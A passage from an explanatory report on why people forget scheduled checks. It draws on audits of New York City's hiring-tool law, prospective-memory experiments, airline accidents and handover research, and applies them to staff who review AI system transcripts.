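An employer may also have paid for an audit without publishing it. If the law covers that employer, failing to post the summary is still a breach, but a different one from never testing the tool. The students may also have missed some posted summaries, since PYMNTS's *Cornell Finds Few Companies Disclose AI Influence on Hiring* says the researchers often found the reports hard and slow to locate. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble when they tried to collect every public audit under the law. They found 116 from July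 2023 to early November 2024, far more than the students' 18, but they searched for audits from any employer over a longer period, so the difference doesn't show that compliance improved.

Wright and colleagues had published their count by January 2024, about six months after enforcement began, when most employers could not yet have been due for a second audit under the law. The count therefore measures whether employers started auditing, not how many later missed a yearly audit, the failure that a reminder might prevent.

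In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems.

This is the most useful comparison in any of the three fields because two groups examined the same documents. The department did all 32 of its reviews, and a simple log would have recorded them as complete. By the Comptroller's count, though, the department found at most one in 17 of the problems. The Comptroller's staff called these problems potential and may have been stricter than the law requires, so the true share is uncertain, but strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The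 department also had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult a city technology office, but it used neither. It is unclear why its staff left these steps out.

The department relied on complaints to decide where to look, and by January 2024 it had received none. This was weak evidence that applicants were content, because when the Comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department.

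The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has since gained staff and money and made algorithmic decisions one of its early priorities. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. Hiring more investigators also won't, alone, settle which employers the law covers.

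### Why none of this gives a rate of forgotten checks

No one can calculate the rate of forgotten checks in any of these fields, because neither the number forgotten nor the number due is available. The hospital survey has no due dates, and nobody knows how many New York employers owed an audit. Uber's managers apparently had no fixed number of recordings to review, and they kept no record of reviews that found nothing. The AI developers' disclosures also lack both numbers.

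The number of forgotten checks is harder to establish than the number due, because logs don't record what people intended to do. Surveys are a poor way to count them, since people can't report lapses they never noticed. When someone finds a missed check months later, the person responsible may not remember what happened.

An organisation could nonetheless calculate a rate for its own checks if it logged a few things as it went along:

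- Every check that falls due, with its owner and deadline. The schedule has to create this entry. If the engineer creates it on starting the check, a forgotten check produces no entry at all, and the log will look perfect. For a check that follows an event, such as the end of a test run, the system that records the event should create the entry.
- When the check started and finished, and what the person examined. For a transcript review, that means which transcripts, out of how many.
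- Every decision to postpone or cancel a check, with the name of whoever made it and the time. A postponement that someone enters after the deadline may be an excuse for a lapse.
- For every check missed without such a decision, a reason, which a colleague asks for within a day or two. The person may have forgotten, remembered and skipped it, thought it was someone else's, or believed that software was doing it.
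- The result of a second look at a random sample of checks that the log shows as done. The New York comparison suggests that this may turn up more than the missing entries do.

Suppose a team has ten weekly checks, so 520 fall due in a year, and 480 are logged as done on time. Managers had postponed 15 in advance. The people responsible for the other 25 say they forgot 10, chose to skip 9, and thought 6 were someone else's job. The team missed 25 of the 505 checks that were not postponed, or about 5%. A better reminder could have prevented at most the 10 forgotten checks, about 2% of the 505.

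These answers depend on people being honest about why they missed a check. Someone who skipped one to meet a deadline may say they forgot, particularly where managers forgive forgetting but punish shortcuts. Other records can sometimes help. If the person dismissed a reminder ten minutes before the deadline, forgetting is less likely, though still possible. The 2% figure is therefore better treated as a rough estimate.

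Small numbers of checks also make it hard to show that lapses are rare. An engineer who reads transcripts every Friday might go a year, or 52 checks, without forgetting. But someone with a true forgetting rate of 5.6% would still have about a one in twenty chance of a year like that, assuming that each Friday is independent of the others. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the engineer would need 299 checks in a row without a lapse, which would take nearly six years. A large organisation can reach that number sooner by pooling many people's checks, but the average may then hide one check that its owner forgets every month.

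## How do people remember to do something later, and when do they forget?

People often forget a deferred task because nothing brings it to mind at the right moment, even though they could say what the task was if asked. An ordinary memory test prompts people to recall something, but prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, requires them to break off from other work unprompted. Dismukes's *Remembrance of Things Future*, a 2010 review written at NASA, describes this as having to "remember to remember".

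Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments in which volunteers work at a computer for an hour or two. None involved staff at AI companies, so applying the findings to checks on AI systems takes some inference.

### The standard experiment

In 1990 the psychologists Einstein and McDaniel devised an experiment that many later researchers adapted. Volunteers do an ongoing task, such as rating how pleasant each word in a series is. They must also press a special key whenever a certain word, such as "dog", appears. The word usually first comes up after five or ten minutes, and nobody repeats the instruction in the meantime. Volunteers sometimes or often fail to press the key, but have little difficulty repeating the instruction afterwards. They keep the intention in memory but fail to retrieve it when they need it.

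The choice of cue can greatly affect whether people remember. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) describes one of the original experiments, in which 24 younger and 24 older people read 42 short lists of words and tried to recall each list aloud. They also had to press a key when they saw a target word, which appeared in only three of the lists. Younger people pressed the key 28% of the time when the target was the familiar word "rake" and 83% of the time when it was the obscure word "sone". Older people scored 36% and 94%. With so few people and three chances each, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very wide.

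An obscure word like "sone" probably works better because it attracts attention and has few associations other than the instruction. "Rake" may also bring gardens and leaves to mind. A close link between the cue and the action also helps. In other experiments that Dismukes reviews, volunteers who had to say a certain word on seeing "church" did much better if that word was "steeple" than if it was "sauce".

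People also miss a cue more often when it lies outside the focus of the ongoing task. In a 1993 experiment by Maylor, volunteers named famous people in photographs. Some had to press a key when the person's name was John, and others when the picture showed a man with a pipe. The first group did better. The naming task required volunteers to think of each person's name, but not to notice a pipe. Psychologists call the name a focal cue and the pipe a non-focal one.

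Someone handling alerts from an AI system could easily face a non-focal cue. Suppose an engineer sorts alerts by severity and has also agreed to forward any that come from a contractor's account. The engineer can sort every alert correctly without looking at the type of account, so sorting well doesn't help them remember to forward the contractor alerts.

### Does a waiting intention use up attention?

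Psychologists disagree about how people remember an intention. Smith and colleagues argue that people can retrieve one only while they keep some attention ready for the opportunity to carry it out. On this preparatory-attention account, remembering always takes some attention away from other tasks, and people miss the opportunity when their readiness lapses.

Smith's group tested this by asking volunteers to decide whether strings of letters were real words. When the volunteers also had to watch for certain target words, they responded more slowly even to strings that were not targets. This suggests that staying prepared took some of their attention. Smith's group adds that people may be unaware of this preparation, so asking volunteers what they were thinking about is not enough to test the theory.

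According to McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess account, people sometimes monitor for the cue, which takes attention, but a good cue can also bring the intention to mind with little effort. The account therefore predicts that monitoring will matter most when the cue is non-focal or only weakly linked to the action.

Two sets of results fit this prediction well. When experimenters stressed the importance of the extra task, volunteers slowed down on the ongoing one, but they caught more cues only if the cues were non-focal. Loft and Yeo (2007) measured volunteers' speed just before a cue appeared and treated an absence of slowing as a sign that monitoring had lapsed. After such lapses, volunteers missed more cues if the link between cue and action was weak, such as saying "table" on seeing "mouth", but not if it was strong, as with "mouth" and "wash". This is hard to reconcile with Smith's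 account, in which a lapse in readiness should harm performance in both cases. Dismukes judged that most of the evidence favoured the multiprocess account but that the dispute was unresolved.

Both accounts treat slowing as a sign that attention has gone elsewhere. In 2015, Heathcote, Loft and Remington offered another explanation, which they called a delay theory. Volunteers may slow down because they briefly hold back their routine answer to give the unusual one time to come to mind. Under this theory, they process each word as efficiently as before but answer more cautiously.

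To tell the two explanations apart, Strickland, Heathcote, Loft and colleagues developed a mathematical model of the decision. In the model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. If the extra task takes capacity from the ongoing one, evidence for the routine answers builds up more slowly. If people are being cautious, they raise the thresholds for those answers. The two changes produce different patterns of speed and error, so researchers can estimate each from the data. The model also allows for a third change, in which seeing the cue itself slows the build-up of evidence for the routine answers, making the intended answer more likely to reach its threshold first.

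The delay theory predicts higher thresholds and unchanged rates. The researchers mostly found this pattern in simple tasks, such as judging strings of letters. In demanding tasks, such as simulated air traffic control, they found that people also shared capacity between the two tasks.

### Sharing capacity in a harder task

Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, varied the difficulty of both tasks in one experiment. They recruited 48 people from a university's student research pool and showed each 1,600 pairs of simulated aircraft on converging paths. The volunteers had up to eight seconds to judge whether each pair would pass within five nautical miles of each other. The answer was fairly obvious in half the blocks and harder to judge in the other half, where the distances were closer to the limit.

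For one pair in five, volunteers had to press a different key, "redirect". The easy rule was to press it if either aircraft's speed ended in 0 or 5. The hard rule was to subtract one speed from the other and press it if the result ended in 7.

The volunteers caught 84% of these cues under the easy rule and 68% under the hard one. The hard rule also slowed their routine judgements from an average of 2.71 seconds to 3.35 seconds. Making the aircraft judgements harder reduced their accuracy from 87% to 72%, but the volunteers caught about 76% of the cues either way.

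Boag and colleagues' model suggests that a heavier workload did harm prospective memory, even though that last result appears to show no harm. When the aircraft judgements were hard, volunteers built up evidence for the redirect response more slowly, but they also required less evidence before pressing the key, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. If this is right, people can be under strain for some time before they miss noticeably more cues.

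Under the hard rule, the volunteers moved capacity from the aircraft to the rule and also waited for more evidence before giving a routine answer. The model fitted the data worse when the researchers removed either mechanism, and worst when they removed the sharing of capacity. So the delay theory seems to be only part of the explanation in demanding work.

The researchers compared only versions of their own model, so another kind of model might explain the results as well or better. Some misses may also have been arithmetic errors rather than forgetting, since someone who remembers the hard rule perfectly can still get the subtraction wrong. The cue came up several times a minute, so the volunteers had little time to forget about it. This makes the experiment much more like an engineer's work at a busy alert desk than a review due once a week.

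### When the cue is a time

In time-based experiments, volunteers have to respond at set times while doing another task. In 1982, Harris and Wilkins placed the clock so that volunteers had to look over their shoulders to see it, which let the researchers count how often they checked the time.

In studies of this type, volunteers typically check the time more often as the target time approaches. When they do not, they are less likely to respond on time. Harris described the strategy as a loop in which a person checks the time, waits, checks again, and acts once the time has come. Each check gives a rough idea of how long the next wait can be.

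But nothing in the loop prompts the next clock check, so the person has to remember to make it. That is also a prospective memory task, and someone absorbed in other work may forget. Harris and Wilkins found that people sometimes failed to respond even when they had checked the time only seconds before.

In 1997, Sellen and colleagues compared how well office staff remembered to do a task in a particular place and at a particular time, using electronic badges the staff already wore. In one week, participants had to press a button on the badge three times whenever they entered a shared room. In another week, they had to do this at three set times of day. They also pressed the button once whenever they happened to think of the task. They thought about the time-based task more often but did it less reliably.

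The shared room seems to have worked as a reminder. When people remembered the task, they had thought about it more often as they approached the room, especially in the last 30 seconds. When they forgot, there was no such increase, but the task often came to mind just after they had left. The time-based task had no place to prompt it, so the extra thoughts about it could come at any point and often didn't help.

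### How an intention fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, put the fading of an intention into an equation:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is a goal's activation (a measure of how easily a person can bring it to mind), n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the goal's age in seconds.

If someone retrieves a goal 10 times in its first 100 seconds, its activation is ln(10/10), or 0. After another 300 seconds without a retrieval, n is still 10 but T has risen to 400, so the activation falls to ln(10/20), or about −0.69. The decline then slows, and the activation takes a further 1,200 seconds to fall by the same amount again.

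In the algebraic version of the model, 0 is also the threshold for retrieval. Activation fluctuates at random, so a goal just below the threshold can still come to mind. With the noise that Altmann and Trafton assume, a goal with an activation of 0 has a 50% chance of clearing the threshold on any one attempt, and a goal at −0.69 has about a 9% chance.

The equation simplifies a longer one and assumes that people space their retrievals evenly over the goal's life. In the example, all ten retrievals came in the first 100 seconds. If they were evenly spaced within that time, the longer equation gives a drop of about 1.2 over the next 300 seconds instead of 0.69. The short equation therefore probably underestimates forgetting for an engineer who thinks hard about a new duty for a minute or two and then turns to other work.

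The equation also leaves out random noise, which the rest of the model includes, and competition from other goals. People retrieve whichever goal is most active, so newer goals can keep them from retrieving an older one that is still fairly strong. Rehearsing every goal more doesn't help, because each goal then interferes with the next.

The most important omission is the effect of cues. In the full model, apart from the occasional lucky fluctuation, a person can recover a buried goal only with a cue that they linked to the goal before turning to other work. An object that the engineer first sees on Friday afternoon won't help unless something about it already brings the review to mind.

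Trafton and Harrison added cues when they applied the model to the 1990 experiment. The strength of the link from a cue to a memory is S − ln(fan), where S is the maximum strength and the fan is the number of memories linked to the cue. They set S at 3.1, so the link has a strength of 3.1 when the cue is linked to one memory and about 0.3 when it is linked to 16. This would explain why people did so much better with "sone" than with "rake".

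The simulated results came very close to the real ones, but the researchers had searched for the settings that best fitted those same results and had given the familiar words more links from the start. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation could work, but it is weak evidence that people's memories actually work that way.

Neither version has a term for the task's importance or the current time. An engineer could remember Friday's review clearly on Wednesday but forget it when it is due.

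### Stress in a robot-control task

Experiments on whether stress makes people more likely to forget planned tasks have given mixed results. McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025), in *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, tested 117 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School and analysed the results of 101, most of them serving officers. Participants steered a real robot through five rooms by video, stopping in each room to sort 30 identity badges into military and civilian.

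They had to remember to press a different key whenever a badge belonged to a medical doctor, which is an ordinary event-based intention. They also had to remember to say the room number aloud after finishing the badges and before driving on. The researchers call this intention activity-based because the only cue is the move from one activity to the next.

To create stress, the researchers gave half the participants difficult and sometimes impossible problems, told them their scores would be compared with their peers', and played continuous white noise through headphones. Some participants in each group also had to listen for pairs of odd numbers while they worked.

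Stress made no difference on the badge task, where participants caught about 93% of the doctors overall. On the room-number task, the stressed group remembered 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that moderate stress narrows attention and so helps with tasks that have no outside cue. Listening for the odd numbers had no clear effect on either task.

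The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, and it would be rash to conclude from it that AI companies should put their reviewers under stress. The researchers had calculated that they needed 152 participants. By the participants' own ratings, the stress was no more than moderate, and a standard anxiety questionnaire showed no difference between the two groups, although a heart measure did. In a later breakdown of the data, the benefit appeared only among people who did the memory tasks in the second half of the session. The study also did not test time-based intentions. One earlier experiment on those found that people did better under stress, and another found no difference.

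The low score of the unstressed group may be more useful. These were mostly experienced officers who had received the instruction only minutes earlier, and they still missed more than half of the room numbers. Scores varied about twice as widely as they would have if everyone had had the same 46% chance of remembering in each room, so some participants probably remembered nearly every time and others hardly at all. The average also leaves out 13 people whom the researchers excluded for forgetting the instruction altogether.

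Finishing a task is evidently a much poorer cue than something on the screen. An engineer who means to read the transcripts "after the weekly run" may therefore remember more reliably if a message appears when the run ends than if they have to notice the end themselves.

### The Friday review

The Friday transcript review has almost none of these advantages, since it is time-based and the rest of the engineer's work may have nothing to do with transcripts. The computer always shows a clock, but the engineer may check it ten times on Friday afternoon to see whether a meeting is about to start and never think of the review.

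All three accounts predict that the engineer will have trouble remembering. On Smith's account, a demanding afternoon leaves the engineer too little attention to stay prepared. On the multiprocess account, the engineer would need to monitor the time or come across a good cue, but has no particular reason to monitor the time and would not naturally come across a cue. The race model is harder to apply because it describes decisions that take a few seconds, but it might fit the moment when the engineer is about to shut the laptop for the weekend. A short pause would give the intention more time to come back, but someone hurrying to catch a train is unlikely to pause.

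The study closest to the Friday review is by Kvavilashvili and Fisher (2007), which Dismukes describes. Volunteers had to telephone the researchers at a set time seven days later and record in a diary each time they thought of the task. On average, they recorded about 8 to 11 such thoughts over the week. Between a quarter and a half had no apparent trigger. Chance encounters, such as seeing a telephone or a watch, set off many of the others.

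The volunteers thought about the call often on the first day, rarely in the middle of the week and most often on the last day. Those who called late did not show this final rise, but everyone called eventually. This is encouraging for a weekly check, since ordinary people can evidently remember an intention through a week of other activities. But the volunteers had only one call to make, and keeping a diary about it probably reminded them of it. An engineer who has been reviewing transcripts every Friday for months has no such diary, and may come across fewer chance reminders of transcripts than the volunteers did of telephones.

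The activation equation would make these volunteers' success very surprising. A week has 604,800 seconds, so a person would need about 778 retrievals to keep activation at 0. Ten retrievals would give an activation of about −4.4. A single conscious thought may count as several retrievals, because Altmann and Trafton assume that a person concentrating on a goal can retrieve it ten times a second, but ten thoughts of two seconds each would still give only 200. Either cues helped the volunteers, or the equation doesn't hold over a week. Altmann and Trafton tested it on a puzzle in which a new goal arose about every seven seconds, so there is little reason to trust it over such a long interval.

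The length of the delay may matter less than one would think. Nigro and Cicogna (2000) asked people to give a message to a second experimenter after ten minutes, two days or two weeks, and found no difference in how well they remembered. However, the experimenter standing in front of them was an excellent cue. Laboratory comparisons of shorter delays, from none to half an hour, have given inconsistent results.

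The direction of the main findings probably applies to a weekly check. People do better with a distinctive cue that they have to notice anyway, and worse when they must act at a set time without one. The office study, which ran for whole weeks, also found that time-based intentions are weak, as the laboratory studies had. The percentages should not be applied to a weekly check. Naval officers failed to mention 54% of room numbers, but that figure does not predict how many Friday reviews an engineer will miss.

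Laboratory findings about attention are the least likely to hold over days or weeks. A volunteer can watch for a word for ten minutes, but probably no one stays prepared for a Friday review from Monday morning onwards. Stressing a task's importance changed how volunteers divided their attention in the laboratory, but in the week-long telephone study it affected neither how often participants thought of the call nor whether they made it. Everyone made the call anyway, which left little room for improvement. Even so, a manager shouldn't assume that telling the engineer the review matters will help the engineer remember it.

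There is hardly any evidence on how well people remember a quarterly check, since a quarter is more than six times as long as the longest interval in any of these studies. Over three months, an engineer may also forget what the check involves, such as which evaluations to repeat and with which settings. Standard experiments are designed to minimize this kind of forgetting. Few people would trust their memory for that long, but those who write the date down still have to remember to look at the note.

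## Why does a change in routine cause checks to be missed?

An engineer who has read transcripts every Friday for a year probably no longer decides each week to do it. A regular part of the day, such as the team's lunch, acts as the cue, and a change in routine can remove that cue.

Most of the evidence comes from aviation. Psychologists at NASA watched airline crews at work, studied accident investigations and read pilots' reports of their own errors. Other researchers ran controlled experiments on interruptions, mostly with students.

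### How practised work runs

Preparing a large airliner for departure takes about a hundred separate actions, according to Dismukes and Nowinski in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*. Pilots do most of them in a fixed order, and with practice each action becomes the cue for the next, so they don't need a separate intention for each one. For example, Dismukes points out in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* that pilots don't normally arrive at work having resolved to lower the landing gear that day.

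People seldom forget a step when they follow the usual order. But Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) point out in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* that relying on predictable cues makes people more likely to forget that step when its cue is missing.

The cue can be something the person has never thought about. Dismukes describes a highly experienced airline captain who landed his private plane with its wheels up. The captain later realized that he habitually lowered the wheels when the runway passed under his wing, as he flew alongside it before turning to land. That day he made a rare straight-in approach, so the runway never passed under the wing, and nothing else reminded him to lower the wheels.

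Postponing a step can have the same effect. At one airline, for example, the captain might always call for the flaps (wing panels that give extra lift at low speed) straight after the checklist that follows engine start. If there is freezing slush on the taxiway, the crew wait until the end of the taxi to keep slush off the flaps. Instead of relying on habit, they now have to remember a one-off intention during several minutes of other work. They may not realize that this makes them more likely to forget the step, so they may not set up a reminder.

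"At the end of the taxi" is also a poor cue because no single sight or sound marks that moment. A crew busy with the last preparations may never think, "This is the end of the taxi." An engineer who puts off a check until "things calm down after the release" has the same problem.

### What the NASA researchers counted

For the first of three studies, a researcher sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights by 36 crews from two airlines, all on Boeing 737s. Two colleagues took part as pilots in one airline's simulator training. The team learned a great deal about how demands on memory arise, but the crews made too few errors to analyse.

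The second study reviewed the official reports on 19 major US airline accidents between 1990 and 2001 that investigators had attributed to crew error. In a slightly wider count, from 1987 to 2001, Dismukes found 27 accidents that crew error had caused or contributed to. A forgotten routine step was central to five of them. Two crews had not set the flaps and slats for take-off. Of the other three, one had not turned up the hydraulic pumps that lower the wheels, one had not switched on the heating that keeps a speed sensor free of ice, and one had not armed the spoilers that help to slow the plane after landing.

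The pilots had carried out all of these steps on thousands of earlier flights. In each case the second pilot didn't notice the omission, and the crew didn't catch it with the checklist either. But accidents are a skewed sample because they include only the occasions when every other safeguard also failed, so they don't show how often crews forget a step and catch it in time.

Incident reports come closer to that. For the third study, the researchers took a random 20% of the reports that airline staff had sent to a confidential reporting system during 2001, which gave them 1,299 to read. They identified memory errors in 105, of which 75 were by pilots. In 74 of the 75, the pilot had forgotten to do something at the right time. Only one report described a failure to recall information, by a crew who remembered another aircraft's instructions as their own. Nowinski and colleagues then sorted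 the 74 by what seemed to be the main cause:

| Main cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak cue | 27 | A controller told a crew to change radio frequency later instead of at once, and they forgot |
| Lapse in monitoring | 19 | A crew dealing with failed instruments climbed past the altitude they had clearance for |
| Habit | 14 | A crew accepted a change of route and then flew the usual one |
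| Poorly formed intention | 14 | A crew switched to another runway but left the heading set for the first |

A change in routine preceded the error in all four examples. The counts are uncertain because many reports involved more than one cause, and two of the researchers judged which mattered most. Reporting is also voluntary and protects pilots from prosecution, which gives them a reason to report errors that might get them into trouble. The figures therefore show what kinds of forgetting occur in airline cockpits but give very little evidence of how often they occur.

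The largest group was 13 reports in which a crew landed without clearance. In 12 of them, the crew had forgotten to change radio frequency and call the control tower. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to change frequency immediately, and they do. In the cases that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told the crew to change at a later point in the approach, so they had to remember to do it without another prompt.

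Crews were then unlikely to notice that they had not been cleared to land, because pilots have nearly always received clearance by that stage of an approach and can easily confuse this landing with the many earlier ones. Most discovered the error just after landing, too late to correct it, when they went to make their usual change to the ground controller's frequency and found the radio still on the approach controller's.

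### Situations in which crews forget

From the three studies, Dismukes and Nowinski derived five situations in which pilots have to rely on prospective memory:

- One-off tasks. A controller asks a crew descending through 15,000 feet to report when they pass 10,000. They have to remember this for about five minutes while flying the plane.
- Habitual tasks. Crews usually do these reliably, for as long as the normal cues are there.
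- Unusual actions in place of habitual ones. A crew who always turn to a heading of 300 degrees after take-off receive an instruction to turn to 330. They have to remember the new heading and also stop themselves from setting the old one.
- Interrupted tasks. Flight attendants, gate agents and mechanics often interrupt pilots who are preparing for departure. A common error is to go on to the next task afterwards and leave the interrupted one unfinished.
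- Several tasks at once. A first officer who is reprogramming the flight computer during the taxi also has to keep looking up to check the captain's route. It is easy to become absorbed in the programming and look up too seldom.

A deliberate plan can lose its cue in the same way as a habit. In a small diary study that Dismukes reports, eight people with graduate training in psychology described 69 things they had meant to do. They had picked out a cue in advance for 22 of these, but in eight of the 22, more than a third, they never came across the cue. They remembered the task in eight of the other 14 cases. The participants chose which intentions to record, so these aren't rates of forgetting in ordinary life.

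### Northwest 255 and Delta 1141

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed just after take-off from Detroit. Its crew had not set the flaps. From the account by Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, one can follow how they came to miss the step:

1. While the plane was taxiing, various tasks repeatedly interrupted the crew's preparations. A controller also assigned them a different runway.
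2. A radio call came in while they were going through the pre-take-off checklist. They answered it, and further unexpected demands followed.
3. They never finished the checklist, which would have alerted them to the position of the flaps.
4. A controller cleared them for take-off, and they accepted without realizing that anything was missing.
5. The circuit that should have warned them about the flaps failed.

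The crash killed all but one of the people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed it to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were extended.

The interruptions and the change of runway had each disrupted the crew's usual order of events. They probably missed the flap setting during one of these disruptions, but nobody can be sure, because neither pilot survived to explain what they had intended or believed. Crews often handle runway changes without trouble, so the disruption made the omission more likely but not inevitable.

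A similar accident happened a year later at Dallas-Fort Worth, after a change that rushed the crew. Delta flight 1141 was in a long queue, and the crew had shut down one of its three engines to save fuel. When they were fourth in line, they restarted it and began their checklists. The controller then unexpectedly told them to pass the other planes and go to the runway, and cleared them for take-off 30 seconds later.

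As the crew hurried to finish, the flight engineer read out the item about the flaps and slats. The first officer promptly gave the usual answer, meaning they were in position, but they were not. The warning system failed here too, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing 12 passengers and two of the crew.

The Detroit crew didn't finish their checklist, while the Dallas crew reached the right item but answered from habit. A log of completed checks would have revealed the Detroit crew's omission but not the Dallas crew's.

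### Do interruptions make people forget?

The accident reports suggest that interruptions make people forget, but the results of experiments conflict, in large part because the experiments tested different things.

Dodhia and Dismukes studied whether people return to a task after an interruption. Students answered 20 blocks of multiple-choice questions on a computer. In five of the blocks, a different set of questions suddenly replaced the one on the screen. The students knew to press a key to return to the old set after finishing the new one. If they did nothing, the screen showed a message that the next section was loading, and that section began two and a half seconds later.

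The students went back only 48% of the time, although they could all explain the rule afterwards. When the interruption began with a four-second blank screen, they went back 65% of the time. A written reminder during those four seconds worked no better than the blank screen, so the benefit seems to have come from the time to think. When the interruption was followed by a pause of 8 to 12 seconds with a countdown on the screen, they went back 88% of the time. In a second experiment, adding the words "End of interruption" to the loading message raised the rate from 52% to 88%.

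These experiments show that people often fail to resume what they were doing after an interruption, and that a few quiet seconds help. But every student was interrupted, so without a comparison group, the results don't show that interruptions make people forget their other intentions.

Finstad, Bink and colleagues (2006), in *Breaks and Task Switches in Prospective Memory*, tested whether breaks and changes of task make people miss a planned action. Students rated words or solved word puzzles, and had to press a key whenever one of four target words appeared. Some worked straight through and others had ten-second breaks. In one experiment with 64 students, those without breaks caught about half of the target words and those with breaks about a third. In another with 87 students, the figures were 80% and 68%. Students who switched from one kind of puzzle to another also tended to miss more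 target words than those who didn't.

This was surprising, because a break gives people a chance to remind themselves of the task, but apparently they don't take it. In a further experiment in which everyone had breaks, students caught 60% of the targets after a blank screen and 75% after a screen that reminded them of the task. The researchers suggest that people set the whole job aside during a break, and that returning to the puzzle reminds them only of the puzzle and not of the targets.

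*Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019) found no harm from interruptions. Students managed planes on a simulated radar screen. When a plane left their sector, it flashed, and they pressed the H key to hand it to the next controller. In each five-minute trial, a message told them to use an arrow key for one particular plane. In half the trials, they then managed a different sector for 27 seconds before returning to the first.

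Across 2,052 of these special handovers by 70 students, the interruption made almost no difference to how often they pressed H by mistake. The published margin of error ranges from lowering the odds of a mistake by about a fifth to raising them by about a quarter, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Students did, however, make more mistakes as the delay between the message and the handover rose from 37 seconds to 77 and then 117.

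| Experiment | What people had to remember | What could remind them at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodhia and Dismukes | To go back to unfinished questions | Only a message about the next section | 48% went back |
| Finstad and colleagues | To press a key for certain words | The word itself, among many others | Breaks lowered the score |
| Wilson and colleagues | To use a different key for one plane | That plane flashing | Interruptions made no clear difference; longer delays did harm |

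The most obvious difference is the cue. Wilson's students could hardly overlook the flashing plane, since they had to respond to it anyway and only needed to remember that this one was special. They also came back to the same screen, with the same planes on it, after the interruption. Dodhia's students had no such help and needed to realize for themselves that an interruption had ended.

Returning to the same screen can't be the whole explanation, because breaks lowered the score in both of the relevant experiments by Finstad and colleagues even for students who came back to the same puzzle. A cue that demands a response may be what protects people. An earlier experiment from Wilson's group fits this idea. Interruptions did not affect the special handovers, but they did harm when students had to deal with a possible collision immediately afterwards, a task without such a reliable cue. This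 is still a guess, because no experiment has changed only the cue.

The findings that pauses helped Dodhia's students and breaks hurt Finstad's may also be compatible. The pauses came just when students needed to form the intention or act on it, while the breaks came at an arbitrary point in between, when there was nothing to do about the target words.

Interruptions at work may still do harm that Wilson's study did not measure, because an interruption in an office usually makes people finish later. The study kept the total delay the same with and without the interruption, which was the right way to separate the effect of interruption from that of delay. The evidence on delay is mixed. A 2001 study, also in simulated air traffic control, found no difference between delays of one minute and five, perhaps because its participants had several special tasks at once and each new instruction reminded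 them of the others.

The students' impressions were misleading. In a questionnaire afterwards, 70% said that the interruption had made the special handover harder than any other task, although their scores hardly changed. Other studies rely on such impressions. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 44 new graduates in air traffic management guide simulated planes to land. Those who had to take a 15-second phone call partway through rated their grasp of the situation at 73 on average, compared with 86 for the others. They may have lost track, but their lower ratings don't show that they forgot anything. Staff may likewise be mistaken when a manager asks them which interruptions cause missed checks.

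### Memory shared with people and objects

The planes on Wilson's screen helped the students remember. Pilots set up similar reminders deliberately. Some put a checklist between the throttles when they have to remember something before take-off, because they can't advance the throttles without noticing it.

Tobias Grundgeiger and Penelope Sanderson studied how nurses in intensive care return to interrupted tasks, and what in their surroundings helps them do so. With colleagues, they argue that remembering in such workplaces depends on the interaction between the person, other people and the equipment, not only on one person's memory. They call this distributed prospective memory. For instance, a nurse might leave an unopened bag of fluid on the bed as a sign that the drip needs changing, or count on a colleague to ask about it.

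If this is right, an organisation can lose part of its memory without anyone becoming more forgetful, for example when someone tidies the bed or the colleague who always asked moves to another ward. The idea is more a way of looking at a workplace than a theory that makes precise predictions, and it doesn't establish how much remembering depends on objects and how much on people. But it does suggest looking, before a routine changes, for whatever has been prompting the check, such as a sticky note, an open browser tab or a talkative colleague.

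### Handovers

A handover between shifts disrupts several of these supports at once. One person's routine ends, and another person has to take on intentions they didn't form. The outgoing person will probably pass on anything they wrote down or worried about, but they may not mention a step they do purely from habit, because they never think of it as a separate task. This is an inference from how habits work, not a finding about handovers.

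The incoming person can also forget information if interrupted while listening. In *Huh, what did they say again?*, Hensen, Koch and colleagues (2026) played people lists of 15 spoken words, mostly terms from clinical psychology, and interrupted each list with another task. People later recalled fewer words when the interruption came late in the list rather than early, and when the interrupting task was demanding. The researchers suggest that a late interruption does more damage because people have more to hold in mind by then. The study tested recall of unconnected words and gave people nothing to remember to do later, so it bears on only one part of a handover. Still, it suggests that a phone call near the end of a long verbal briefing is worse than one at the beginning.

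Hospitals have tried to make handovers less dependent on what the outgoing doctor remembers. In the best-known method, I-PASS, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. In a trial at nine children's hospitals, doctors made fewer medical errors after the hospitals introduced I-PASS.

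The trial compared hospitals before and after they adopted the new format, with no control group, so other improvements at the time could explain part of the difference. The hospitals also introduced training at the same time, so it isn't possible to tell which helped. The researchers counted medical errors in general, not just forgotten tasks. For an AI team, the most relevant parts of the format are probably the to-do list and the repetition, which gives both people a chance to notice that something is missing.

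### Changed weeks in an AI team

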